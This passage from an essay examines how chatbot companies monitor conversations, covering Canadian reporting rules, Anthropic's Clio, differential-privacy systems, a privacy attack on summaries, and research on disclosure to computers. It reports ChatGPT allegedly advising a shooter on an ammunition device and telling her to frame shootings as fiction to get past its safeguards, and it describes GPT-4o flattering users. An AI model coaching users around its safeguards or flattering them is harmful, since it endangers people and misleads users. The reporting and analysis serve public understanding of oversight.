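Canadians who want regulation disagree about whether the bill is enough. Eby asked for a single national threshold for reports, which the guidelines would supply in a softer form. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, asked the federal government in September to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks those changes are unnecessary. He told The Canadian Press that existing offences and the bill's new duties would give prosecutors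 adequate tools (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on details yet to come (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026).

Civil libertarians object to the incentives. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in the Epoch Times, warns that unclear obligations and fines tied to global revenue will push chatbot companies into acting as intermediaries between users and the police. Companies have an incentive to over-report, because failing to report a killer could cost them far more than losing a harmless novelist as a customer.

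Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, would go further than the bill. He now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. He argues that the police should decide whether a threat is credible, because the people who now judge a company's safety systems also profit from the product. He also believes OpenAI has been reluctant to share what it finds because each report reveals how ChatGPT may be adding to the danger. He suggests that AI companies should file suspicious activity reports with federal investigators, as banks do.

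The Tumbler Ridge case supports Marple on one point, since only the police could have combined the chats with what they knew about the guns. But the banking comparison also shows the plan's drawbacks. American banks file millions of these reports a year, and the law forbids them to tell the customer. A chatbot company's reports would describe what people had been thinking, often at a bad moment, rather than the payments they had made. Marple's plan would also add readers with the power to make arrests.

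*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article published by the University of Minnesota, also favors a reporting law, arguing that experts would screen threats better than companies do. It cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which already requires large platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. Many of the same companies operate in Europe, so the article expects them to adapt easily. It concedes that lawmakers must first address serious privacy concerns, including OpenAI's worry about police turning up at people's homes.

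In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning users that it could be dangerous. The state's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. The lawsuit is more about the product than about a failure to alert anyone. A company could respond by making its chatbot safer, but it would first have to find out how the current one behaves.

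### Reading conversations to find faults in the model

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT itself of encouraging Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that they quote her conversations selectively, and that the model refused her more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures count the times its safeguards worked, so we can't tell from them what ChatGPT wrote when the safeguards failed.

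The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarizes examples that the magazine Mother Jones published, citing unnamed sources. ChatGPT reportedly called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute" and advised her on improving it. It also reportedly told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. A person reading a conversation like that would see the problem at once, but software that counts refusals would record it as mostly safe. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations sealed as a whole, so the public may be able to check some of these claims.

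The best-documented fault of this kind in an OpenAI model is flattery. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that praised users' ideas even when they were foolish. Users complained and posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In an account published that May, the company said that its automated evaluations had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the update, but that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery and trusted the evaluations and trial over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

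People noticed this fault before the automated tests detected it. The testers were talking to the model themselves, and the users chose to share what they had seen, so neither group was reading strangers' private conversations. The episode alone is evidence that human judgment is useful, but only weak evidence for human review of private conversations.

Delusions make a stronger case for review. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and that its safeguards could weaken in very long conversations. It did not explain how much of this its staff had learned by reading chats. In November The New York Times reported that an early sign had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from users about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. At that time OpenAI had no classifier for the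 problem because it had not known the problem existed, and its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and illegal material, but not yet for psychological distress.

Emails are a poor way to discover such a fault, because a man who believes a chatbot has helped him make a world-changing discovery has no reason to complain and may well click the thumbs-up button. OpenAI had added a training signal based on such clicks to the April update, and later concluded that it had helped weaken the model's resistance to flattery.

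In December 2025, Anthropic described a test built from real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users had chosen to share through its feedback button. The conversations had begun with older versions of Claude, and Anthropic had newer models continue them to see whether they would change course. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for an older model, Opus 4.1. Both models had scored above 97 percent on single messages that clearly signaled risk, so the real conversations revealed a weakness that the simpler test had missed.

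Reading only the conversations that users submit with a feedback button avoids most of the privacy objection, because those users have agreed to let the company see the exchange, but it misses everyone who noticed nothing wrong. Reading only flagged conversations also misses people, because software flags the dangers its makers already know about. To find the next fault of this kind, a company would have to examine ordinary conversations that were neither flagged nor reported, and most of the people who wrote them would have given it no reason to look.

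## The case for monitoring by machines, with people seeing only summaries

Software can examine more ordinary conversations than any staff could read, without showing them to a person. This allows a middle position, in which software would monitor every conversation, respond within it when a user seems to be in danger, and show staff only summaries of what large numbers of users are doing. A user could then admit something shameful without a stranger reading it, and the company could still learn that its chatbot flatters people or that spammers are using it.

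The summaries must be accurate enough to act on without revealing what individual users confided. The position also assumes that staff rarely need more than a summary, which is the hardest part to defend.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built the best-documented system for aggregate analysis, in which machines summarize many conversations and staff see only group patterns. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a program that uses Claude to sort and summarize what users write. Privacy was one reason for building it. The paper also notes that reading chats is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and that no team could read the millions of messages users send each day. Anthropic now calls the program Anthropic Insights, but most researchers still call it Clio.

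Suppose a nurse writes to Claude: "I work nights at St. Brendan's in Millfield and I've started drinking before my shifts. How do I stop without Carol, my manager, finding out?"

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary code counts the messages. A small, cheap model identifies the language and answers questions such as what the user wants, under instructions to omit names and other identifying details. For the nurse's conversation, it might write "get advice on stopping drinking before work without an employer finding out". If the model follows its instructions, its answer won't mention the hospital, the town or Carol.

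Another model turns that sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the conversations into clusters, putting each one in the cluster whose average embedding is closest. The nurse's conversation might join a few hundred others about drinking and work. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.

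A larger model reads a sample of the short summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a description, again under instructions to leave out private information. The title here might be "Advise on cutting down on alcohol and handling its effects at work". Claude then grades the description for privacy from 1 (it could identify an individual) to 5 (it could identify nobody), and Clio removes clusters that score below 3. Finally, Clio sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad heading about health and click down to the nurse's cluster.

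The analyst learns roughly how many people asked about drinking and work, but she doesn't learn about Millfield and can't help the nurse or the nurse's patients.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

### How accurate the summaries are

To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages, then checked whether Clio assigned each to the correct category out of 20. Clio was right 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84 percent on a second set of invented conversations, which were about harmful topics. The researchers suspect that Claude's evasiveness about such topics spoiled some of the test conversations and some of the summaries. Still, a company that monitors for misuse should expect accuracy closer to the lower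 figure.

Anthropic also had people compare 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries, and they judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Half of the conversations were random, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged the other half. The inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the topics in a long conversation. So Anthropic needed people to read some conversations to show that the summaries worked as a substitute for human review, and it would presumably need them to read more whenever it changed the underlying model.

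To measure privacy, Tamkin and colleagues ran the automated grader at three stages on a sample of 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, about 1.5 percent of the individual summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. They had tested the grader on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details, and it judged 98 percent correctly.

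Those accuracy figures are about topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 tests did not cover judgments about Claude's behavior or a user's emotions. Recognizing flattery and delusion, which OpenAI was slow to notice in GPT-4o, requires such judgments.

Anthropic also warns that the tool tends to exaggerate. Its instructions encourage Claude to name harms plainly, so Claude can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". If Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will. Anthropic strongly recommends against using the resulting clusters to estimate how common a harm is.

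In a pilot, teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only aggregated results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that the error is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them. The teams therefore tried their questions first on WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading results about Claude's users. A company that wanted to know whether its model had begun to flatter people could use a summary to decide where to look, but somebody would still have to read the conversations.

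### What ordinary classifiers missed

Clio has been more clearly useful for checking other software. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate 500,000 conversations by how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's ordinary classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The disagreements showed that the classifiers missed some content they should have flagged and flagged some harmless conversations. They often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked Claude to translate it, and they flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They wrongly flagged programmers with questions about security, Dungeons & Dragons players calculating how much damage a sword does, and job seekers who wanted help with their résumés, perhaps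 because résumés are full of personal information. Correcting these false flags could protect candor even at a company that keeps its human reviewers, because fewer harmless conversations would reach them.

Clio also found abuse that someone reading conversations one at a time would have missed. Many accounts were asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. They turned out to be an automated network producing spam, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

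A weakness of the comparison with the classifiers is that it treats Claude's ratings as the truth. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of the 200 conversations that people read. That is good, but Claude and the classifiers could still miss the same kind of harm, and their ratings would then agree even though both were wrong.

### From a cluster back to an account

When Clio turns up a suspicious cluster, a small number of authorized staff can open the conversations in it. Anthropic did not rely on a summary alone to ban the spam network. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account for the public, gives "incite hateful behavior" as an example of a cluster title that could lead staff to individual accounts.

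For safety work, Anthropic uses a different version of Clio that has no minimum cluster sizes or automated privacy check, and staff can trace its results to particular accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* likewise explains that employees get no access to raw conversations when they use Clio for research, but that a safety run can lead them to a user. Without a minimum cluster size, the nurse, who is one of several hundred in a research run, could be in a cluster by herself.

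Human reviewers return at this stage partly for accuracy. A cluster of rule-breakers may include someone who did nothing wrong, so Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not automatically punish users based on Clio's clusters. A person who checks whether a user belongs in the cluster has to read what the user wrote.

Anthropic also had little choice about dropping the minimum group sizes, because a rule that hides small groups also hides a lone person planning an attack. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". Anthropic would have learned nothing about the woman in Florida from the research version, and OpenAI would have learned nothing about Jesse Van Rootselaar from a similar tool. Supporters of summaries can accept missing such people, or they can let software single out individuals, in which case someone has to decide what to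 do about them.

### Differential privacy

Even in research, Clio's protections can fail. They consist mostly of instructions to a model, which it may not follow. Minimum group sizes don't always help either. In Anthropic's example, 70 percent of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 percent show medium. Readers can work out that the one remaining user was highly frustrated, even though Clio suppressed that number. Anthropic considers this a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person.

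Tamkin and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to give formal guarantees for a system that produces rich descriptions in prose. The guarantee most researchers want is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a published result. Let D be a set of conversations and D′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. Let M be a program that turns the conversations into a published result and uses some randomness to do it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

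Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D includes the nurse's conversation and D′ does not. If ε and δ are both zero, every result is equally likely with or without her conversation, so nobody can learn from the result whether she wrote anything. If ε is 0.1, her conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times, which guarantees almost no protection. δ is a small amount by which the probability may exceed the limit set by ε, often about one in 100,000.

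The program does this by adding random noise to its counts. The guarantee holds however much an outsider already knows, even if the outsider is Carol. But it covers only what Carol could learn from the nurse's own conversation. If the published summary suggested that many night nurses drink before work, Carol might still start to wonder about the nurse. Each new release also weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up, so a company has to limit the total.

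Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) built *Urania*, a system like Clio that satisfies the definition. Urania adds noise when it places the cluster centers and when it measures cluster sizes. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes a cluster's description receives only the cluster's most common keywords, not the conversations, so it can't repeat secrets from them even if it fails to follow its instructions.

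This loses a great deal of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on the same public chats and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also covered.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

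The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to about 300 at the high one. Language models that compared the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time, perhaps because keywords keep a description short. But when a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noise systematically removes some types of conversation, but could not tell which. If it mostly removes unusual ones, the method works worst on the conversations a safety team most needs to see.

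Newer methods lose less. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), also working with Google, developed *SHIP*, which starts from the questions an analyst wants to ask and builds a table of artificial records whose statistics resemble those of the real conversations. At ε = 1, the table supported correct answers to 63 percent of test questions about WildChat, against 6 percent for Urania. They say this gap is to be expected because SHIP was designed for this kind of test and Urania was not. SHIP did badly at showing how a conversation moves through a long series of topics, which is a problem for anyone looking for warning signs that build up slowly.

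Google has also used Urania on its own customers' data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. No researcher looked at an image or a prompt. The total ε was at most 0.04, so, apart from δ, one conversation could make any result only about 4 percent more likely. Strict privacy is evidently workable when there is a lot of data and the questions are broad. The noise needed to hide one conversation doesn't grow with the number of conversations, so it matters less in a count of thousands than in a count of ten.

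But Tucker-Ray and colleagues wanted to know what people make pictures of, not whether any of them was in danger. Staff can't learn from a differentially private summary whether a particular person is in danger, however much the method improves, because the result must barely change when any one conversation is removed.

Urania's guarantee also applies per conversation rather than per person. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night for a year contributes hundreds of conversations, and the protection for all of them together is much weaker than for any one.

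### Tests of what summaries leak

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested how much a determined attacker could learn from Clio's summaries. They ran their own copy of the system, not Anthropic's, and mixed invented medical conversations into chats from WildChat. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to work out the person's disease.

When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker confidently named the disease in 17 percent of cases and was right every time. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the figure was about 65 percent, which is the one given in the paper's abstract. These tests used a pool of about 1,000 chats, far fewer than Anthropic analyzes. In another round, where the attacker knew five symptoms, the rate for Claude models fell from 26 percent in a pool of 1,000 chats to 8 percent in 10,000 and 2 percent in 100,000. Each attempt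 targeted one person, so the 2 percent rate doesn't mean that an attacker could expose 2 percent of all users at once.

The result for the automated privacy check is more worrying. Across four families of models, Annamalai and colleagues gave the check 163 cluster descriptions from which they had confidently extracted a disease. It rejected none of them and gave more than half of them the top grade for privacy. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common details. Tamkin and colleagues relied on the same kind of check when they reported no private information in Clio's cluster descriptions, so the check is not good evidence for their claim, though the claim may be correct.

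Differential privacy helped even at settings too weak for normal use. For Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right 100 percent of the time against Clio, but only 48 percent of the time against a version of Urania with ε = 25.

The researchers told Anthropic about the attack. The company acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and described defenses it was exploring, including better filters. In August 2026, the company published the results of an outside audit in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters in the research pilot. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

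The audit and the experiment are compatible, because the auditors worked from published material while Annamalai and colleagues simulated an attacker who also interferes with the system. Anthropic considers such interference possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a privacy audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. At the scale of Anthropic's studies, the nurse probably has little to fear from a published summary. But careful summaries don't protect the original conversation, which remains on the company's servers, where a court can demand it.

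### Help inside the conversation

Under the middle position, a count of people who drink before work doesn't help the nurse tonight, so the chatbot itself has to notice that she needs help.

ChatGPT may not be able to tell from a single chat that a user is in danger. Suppose a man tells it one evening that he sees no reason to go on living. The following week, in a new conversation, he asks for help writing a will and finding a home for his dog. The second request is ordinary on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries for such cases. A specially trained model writes these short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can take them into account later. With such a note, ChatGPT could ask the man how he is before helping with the will.

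OpenAI limits the notes to acute situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. It keeps them "only for a limited time", without saying how long, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the model should write a note and how much of the past to include.

In tests that simulated dangerous situations spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, gave safe responses 39 percent more often for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent more often for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 39 percent gain could mean a rise from 20 percent to 28 or from 70 percent to 97. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

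The lower score for accuracy matters because a mistaken note affects later conversations. If a note attributed a fictional narrator's suicidal thoughts to the novelist who wrote them, the novelist might find ChatGPT oddly cautious for weeks without knowing why. The announcement does not mention any way for users to read or correct the notes. The notes are also another record of a person's worst moments, though a shorter one than the conversation.

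At least some alerts sent to people outside the chat still need human readers. OpenAI uses human reviewers as well as software for its alerts to parents, so a stranger at the company may read a conversation that the parent never sees. Adults would be able to choose a trusted contact to receive alerts, but in April 2026 the company did not say whether a person would check each alert.

OpenAI could remove the reviewers and let software send the alerts, but then false alarms would go straight to parents and frighten them. Teenagers might not feel they had more privacy, either. A girl who hasn't told her mother that she cuts herself may mind a text message to her mother much more than a reviewer she will never meet. Adults have more control because they can choose a contact they would have told anyway, or choose nobody.

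### Whether a machine's scan is surveillance

A critic could say that machine monitoring only replaces one watcher with another. Software that reads every message, keeps notes and can alert a parent does the same job as a human monitor, more thoroughly. Human review has always been limited because readers are slow and expensive, but software that costs a twentieth of a cent per conversation removes that limit.

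Supporters can reply that a chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so anyone who uses one has already let a machine read the conversation. A second program that only counts topics changes little for the user, and under a strict form of differential privacy, its published results would be almost the same if the user had never written. Shame also depends on what other people might think, and nobody thinks less of the nurse because a program put her in a cluster.

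Having machines monitor conversations while people see only summaries helps users who fear embarrassment, but does little for those who fear consequences. A father afraid of losing custody has little reason to care that a machine read his message first if the scan can lead to a reviewer who can call the police. He would need to know what the company does after the scan, and the answer for the research version of Anthropic's Clio is the opposite of the answer for the safety version.

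Software that sorts conversations by topic to find spammers could also find union organizers if a company or a government told it to. Tamkin and colleagues list misuse against civil liberties among Clio's risks. They also note that group data can expose something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members. Anthropic restricts who can use the tool, limits the data it collects and does not let Clio analyze users by location. It also consulted civil society groups about subjects including government access to data. These limits are mostly company policy, which Anthropic could change. Some of them could be enforced by trusted execution environments, hardware that keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator.

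Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive and trust AI assistants less because of it. Their remedy is to be open about what it does. Openness is fairer than scanning in secret, but it also reveals the monitoring to users who had assumed they were alone. The researchers did not measure how many people would say less as a result, or whether those people would mind being monitored by a program less than by a person.

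## Does believing that a person is watching make people say less?

The case against human review depends on the prediction that people say less when they think somebody may read their words. To test this, researchers can ask two groups the same embarrassing questions, tell only one group that a person is listening, and compare the answers. Few experiments have done exactly that. Most changed several things at once, and the earliest replaced an interviewer with a computer.

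### Questions on a computer

In 1973 the psychiatrist John Greist and his colleagues published a computer interview for predicting suicide risk. According to *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014), people liked it better than traditional assessments and gave more honest answers about suicidal thoughts. Researchers seldom know the truth about a stranger's suicidal thoughts or drug use, so they generally judge honesty by which method draws out more admissions.

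In *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, Weisband and Kiesler (1996) combined 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that each compared a computer form with a paper form, a face-to-face interview or both. For each experiment, they calculated an effect size (d), which is the average disclosure on the computer minus the average in the other format, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. The mean effect was 0.33, which means that the average person at a computer discloses more than about 63 percent of people do in the other format.

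The results varied too much for one number to describe them all, and when Weisband and Kiesler removed six outliers, the mean fell to 0.21. The effect depended most on what the computer replaced. It was 0.62 against face-to-face interviews but only 0.20 against paper forms. An interviewer hears each answer immediately, whereas someone reads the answers on a paper or computer form later. So most of the computer's advantage over interviews seems to come from removing the interviewer rather than from the computer itself.

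The effect was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), and larger for medical and psychiatric patients than for students or other adults. This fits the claim that people with the most to lose are the first to hold back, but Weisband and Kiesler caution that the patients may also have been poorer and less familiar with computers than the other participants.

The advantage shrank over the years. It averaged 0.63 in studies published up to 1982, 0.28 in the next four years and 0.44 from 1987 to 1991, and then it fell again. The decline remained when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive questions or only at patients. They suspected that people were learning what computers could do with their answers. If so, students, who presumably knew computers better, should have shown a smaller effect than other adults, but they didn't. Another possibility is that some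 of the early "disclosures" were slips, since early programs often didn't let people go back and change an answer.

A later meta-analysis, *Reflecting on Connecting*, found that people who talked face to face disclosed more, on average, than people who talked to someone through a computer. The result depended on how the studies measured disclosure, whether they were surveys or experiments, and whether people used text or video. It doesn't contradict the research on forms, because the people using computers were still talking to a person.

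### Mere presence and mere belief

Gratch and colleagues separate two things that a computer form takes away, mere presence and mere belief. Mere presence is being in a room with another person, and mere belief is thinking that a person is observing and judging one's answers, whether or not anyone is. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone who confesses over the telephone knows that someone is listening but is alone in the room.

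For the opposite case, Gratch and colleagues cite a survey technique that Charles Turner and others described in 1992. An interviewer sits with the respondent and reads the questions aloud, but the respondent writes the answers on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than when the interviewer learns their answers, even though they know somebody will eventually open the envelope.

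An employee who reads flagged chats is more like the person who opens a survey envelope than an interviewer across the table. The employee reads the chat later, if at all, and the user never sees him. If people respond to human review as they do to survey envelopes, it should make them hold back less than a live listener would. But the people who open survey envelopes only count the answers, while a reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic can prompt a call to the police.

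### The interviewer who might have been a puppet

Gratch, Gale Lucas and two others at the University of Southern California and Bard College designed an experiment to isolate the effect of believing that a person is watching. They recruited 239 adults through the classified-ads site Craigslist. Each talked to SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who interviews people aloud. She began with easy questions, such as where the person was from, and then asked about symptoms, such as trouble sleeping. She finished with cheerful topics, such as what the person was most proud of. She nodded, smiled and offered remarks like "I'm sorry to hear that".

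In one version of SimSensei, software ran the whole interview. In the other, a hidden operator decided when the woman spoke, what she followed up on and when she nodded. The researchers told participants in each version one of two stories, chosen at random. Some heard that an artificial intelligence would hold the conversation. Others heard that the woman was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them. Both stories promised anonymity, and nobody sat in the room with the participant. As a result, some people talked to software while believing that a person was listening, and others talked to a hidden operator whom they took for software.

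Afterward, everyone filled in questionnaires. One measured fear of negative evaluation, with statements about fearing that the interviewer would notice one's shortcomings. Another measured impression management, which means shaping one's answers to look good to others. A third measured how easy they found the system to use.

| Average score | Believed a computer ran it | Believed a person ran it | A computer did run it | A person did run it |
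|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.95 | 17.19 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 58.38 | 57.68 |
| Usability | 72.46 | 68.54 | 67.16 | 73.85 |

People who believed that a person was listening were more afraid of being judged and tried harder to look good. Whether a person was actually listening made no detectable difference to either score. The automated version scored lower on usability, probably because it made more mistakes, but those mistakes didn't make participants noticeably more afraid. One participant complained about the people in the other room: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

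### Checking the numbers

Gratch and colleagues report an effect size of 0.75 for fear, which most psychologists would call fairly large. That figure doesn't fit the rest of their results. When two groups are about the same size, d is roughly twice the square root of the F statistic divided by its second degree of freedom. For fear, the paper gives F(1, 130) = 4.90, so

d ≈ 2 × √(4.90 / 130) ≈ 0.39

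The same formula reproduces the paper's two effect sizes for usability, 0.30 and 0.52, and the standard errors for fear also point to a value just under 0.4. So 0.75 is almost certainly a mistake, and the real effect on fear was about half as large, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.73. For impression management, the formula gives 0.33, slightly below the paper's 0.37. The p-value is about 0.051, rounded to 0.05 in the paper, so the result just misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

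The exclusions are a bigger problem. The researchers recruited 239 people and kept 154. They removed 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had learned which story the participant heard, and everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the woman, so at least 64 people must have answered wrongly. Nine more sessions were lost to software failures, and another 11 people did not complete the questionnaire on fear.

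Excluding people who didn't believe the story made sense because the researchers wanted to know the effect of belief. But randomization only guarantees comparable groups if everyone stays in. Suspicious people might be more likely to disbelieve one story than the other, and suspicion presumably affects how much a person fears being judged. The exclusions also make the result harder to apply to a company. OpenAI can tell users that staff may read their chats, but it can't remove those who ignore the notice or don't believe it, so the effect of telling people could be smaller than the effect of belief.

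The recruits were not patients, either, and little depended on what they said. None of them risked losing custody of a child or getting a visit from the police, so the experiment may understate how much a human reader would inhibit a frightened user. It may also overstate the effect, because the imaginary colleague was supposedly watching them live on video, whereas most chatbot users will never have a human reader.

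### From fear to words

*It's Only a Computer* measured only how people felt, and people can feel nervous and still tell the truth. A companion article by Lucas and others, published the same year in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, looked at what they did. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an observer judged how willing participants were to disclose from their responses to sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their families. People who believed they were talking only to a computer opened up more, and video analysis found more intense expressions of sadness on their faces.

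This makes the questionnaire results more credible, since people are unlikely to fake a sad face to match their answers. But it comes from the same experiment, with the same recruits and the same two stories, so it is not a replication.

Lucas told USC Today, the university's news site, that there is a difference between what people will admit "in person versus anonymously". That reasonably summarizes the older research on interviews. Her own experiment was narrower and more useful for judging human review, because all the participants sat alone and were promised anonymity. The difference therefore came from what they were told about the colleague next door.

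### Soldiers and their symptoms

The US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped pay for this work. American soldiers returning from deployment fill in the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, which asks about symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Their answers go into their military health records, and soldiers worry that they could lose an assignment or a security clearance if they admit to nightmares.

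Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, tried the animated interviewer on a Colorado National Guard unit that had just spent a year in Afghanistan. All 29 soldiers they asked took part, and 24 had usable data. Each soldier answered questions about three symptoms (unwanted memories, avoidance and jumpiness) on the official form, on an anonymous copy, and aloud to the interviewer. Based on the averages, the 24 soldiers reported about 6 symptoms in total on the official form, 8 on the anonymous copy and 19 to the interviewer.

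This result seems to support confiding in machines more than it supports the theory that people hold back because someone will read what they say. On the anonymous form, which removed the Army as a reader, the soldiers admitted to only two more symptoms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They admitted to eleven more when a machine with a friendly face asked them to talk. Lucas and colleagues therefore credit rapport, the sense of connection that a good listener creates, as well as anonymity.

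The study had only 24 soldiers, so it could have missed a real effect of anonymity. In a larger study from 2011, which Lucas and colleagues discuss, soldiers who filled in the form anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health problems as the whole group did officially. But only 1,712 of the 3,502 soldiers volunteered for the anonymous version, and those with more to report may have been more likely to volunteer.

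In a second study, Lucas and colleagues recruited 132 service members and veterans and analyzed data from 126. This study had no official form, and its anonymous form used the same wording as the interviewer. The gap nearly closed, with people reporting an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form (p = 0.08). The difference was clear only among people who had scored below the median on a separate checklist for post-traumatic stress. They reported an average of 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. People who scored higher reported about the same number both ways.

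Lucas and colleagues suggest that the interviewer could detect people who play down their symptoms on forms. That may be right, but the interview also differed from the form in ways unrelated to candor. Everyone filled in the anonymous form first, so they had already thought about their symptoms before the interview. The interviewer said "Can you tell me about" a symptom, which invites a story, and two coders later coded each answer as a yes or a no. A veteran who has had one bad dream may feel that it isn't worth ticking on a form, but mention it when asked to talk. The interviewer's total would then include an extra symptom even though he hadn't hidden anything.

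Any change of format is a weak test of the effect of being watched. Moving from an interview to a form, or from a form to an animated woman, changes the wording, order, effort and warmth as well as the audience. The experiment with the two stories is better evidence, despite its exclusions, because the researchers tried to change only what people believed about the audience.

In the National Guard study, the researchers told the soldiers that nobody would observe them during the interview and that nobody outside the research team would get the video recordings. A soldier could easily infer that somebody on the team might watch the video later, but the soldiers still disclosed more to the interviewer than on the form. The prospect of being watched later for a limited purpose evidently did not stop them from disclosing more, though the researchers had no power over their careers.

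### When people say more to a human

Newer experiments have found that people sometimes write more when they think they are talking to a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) varied what participants were told about their partner separately from who had actually written the partner's answers, much as the California experiment had. In one of their two studies, 334 German university students traded answers to personal questions with a partner online. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, using some written by real students and others written by Google's PaLM 2 language model in the voices of invented students. With either kind of answer, some participants were told that their partner was human and others that it was an AI.

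Participants who thought they were dealing with an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to their partner. The effect on closeness was small, about 0.24 by the same formula as before. Kleinert and colleagues think people were less motivated to make an effort for a machine.

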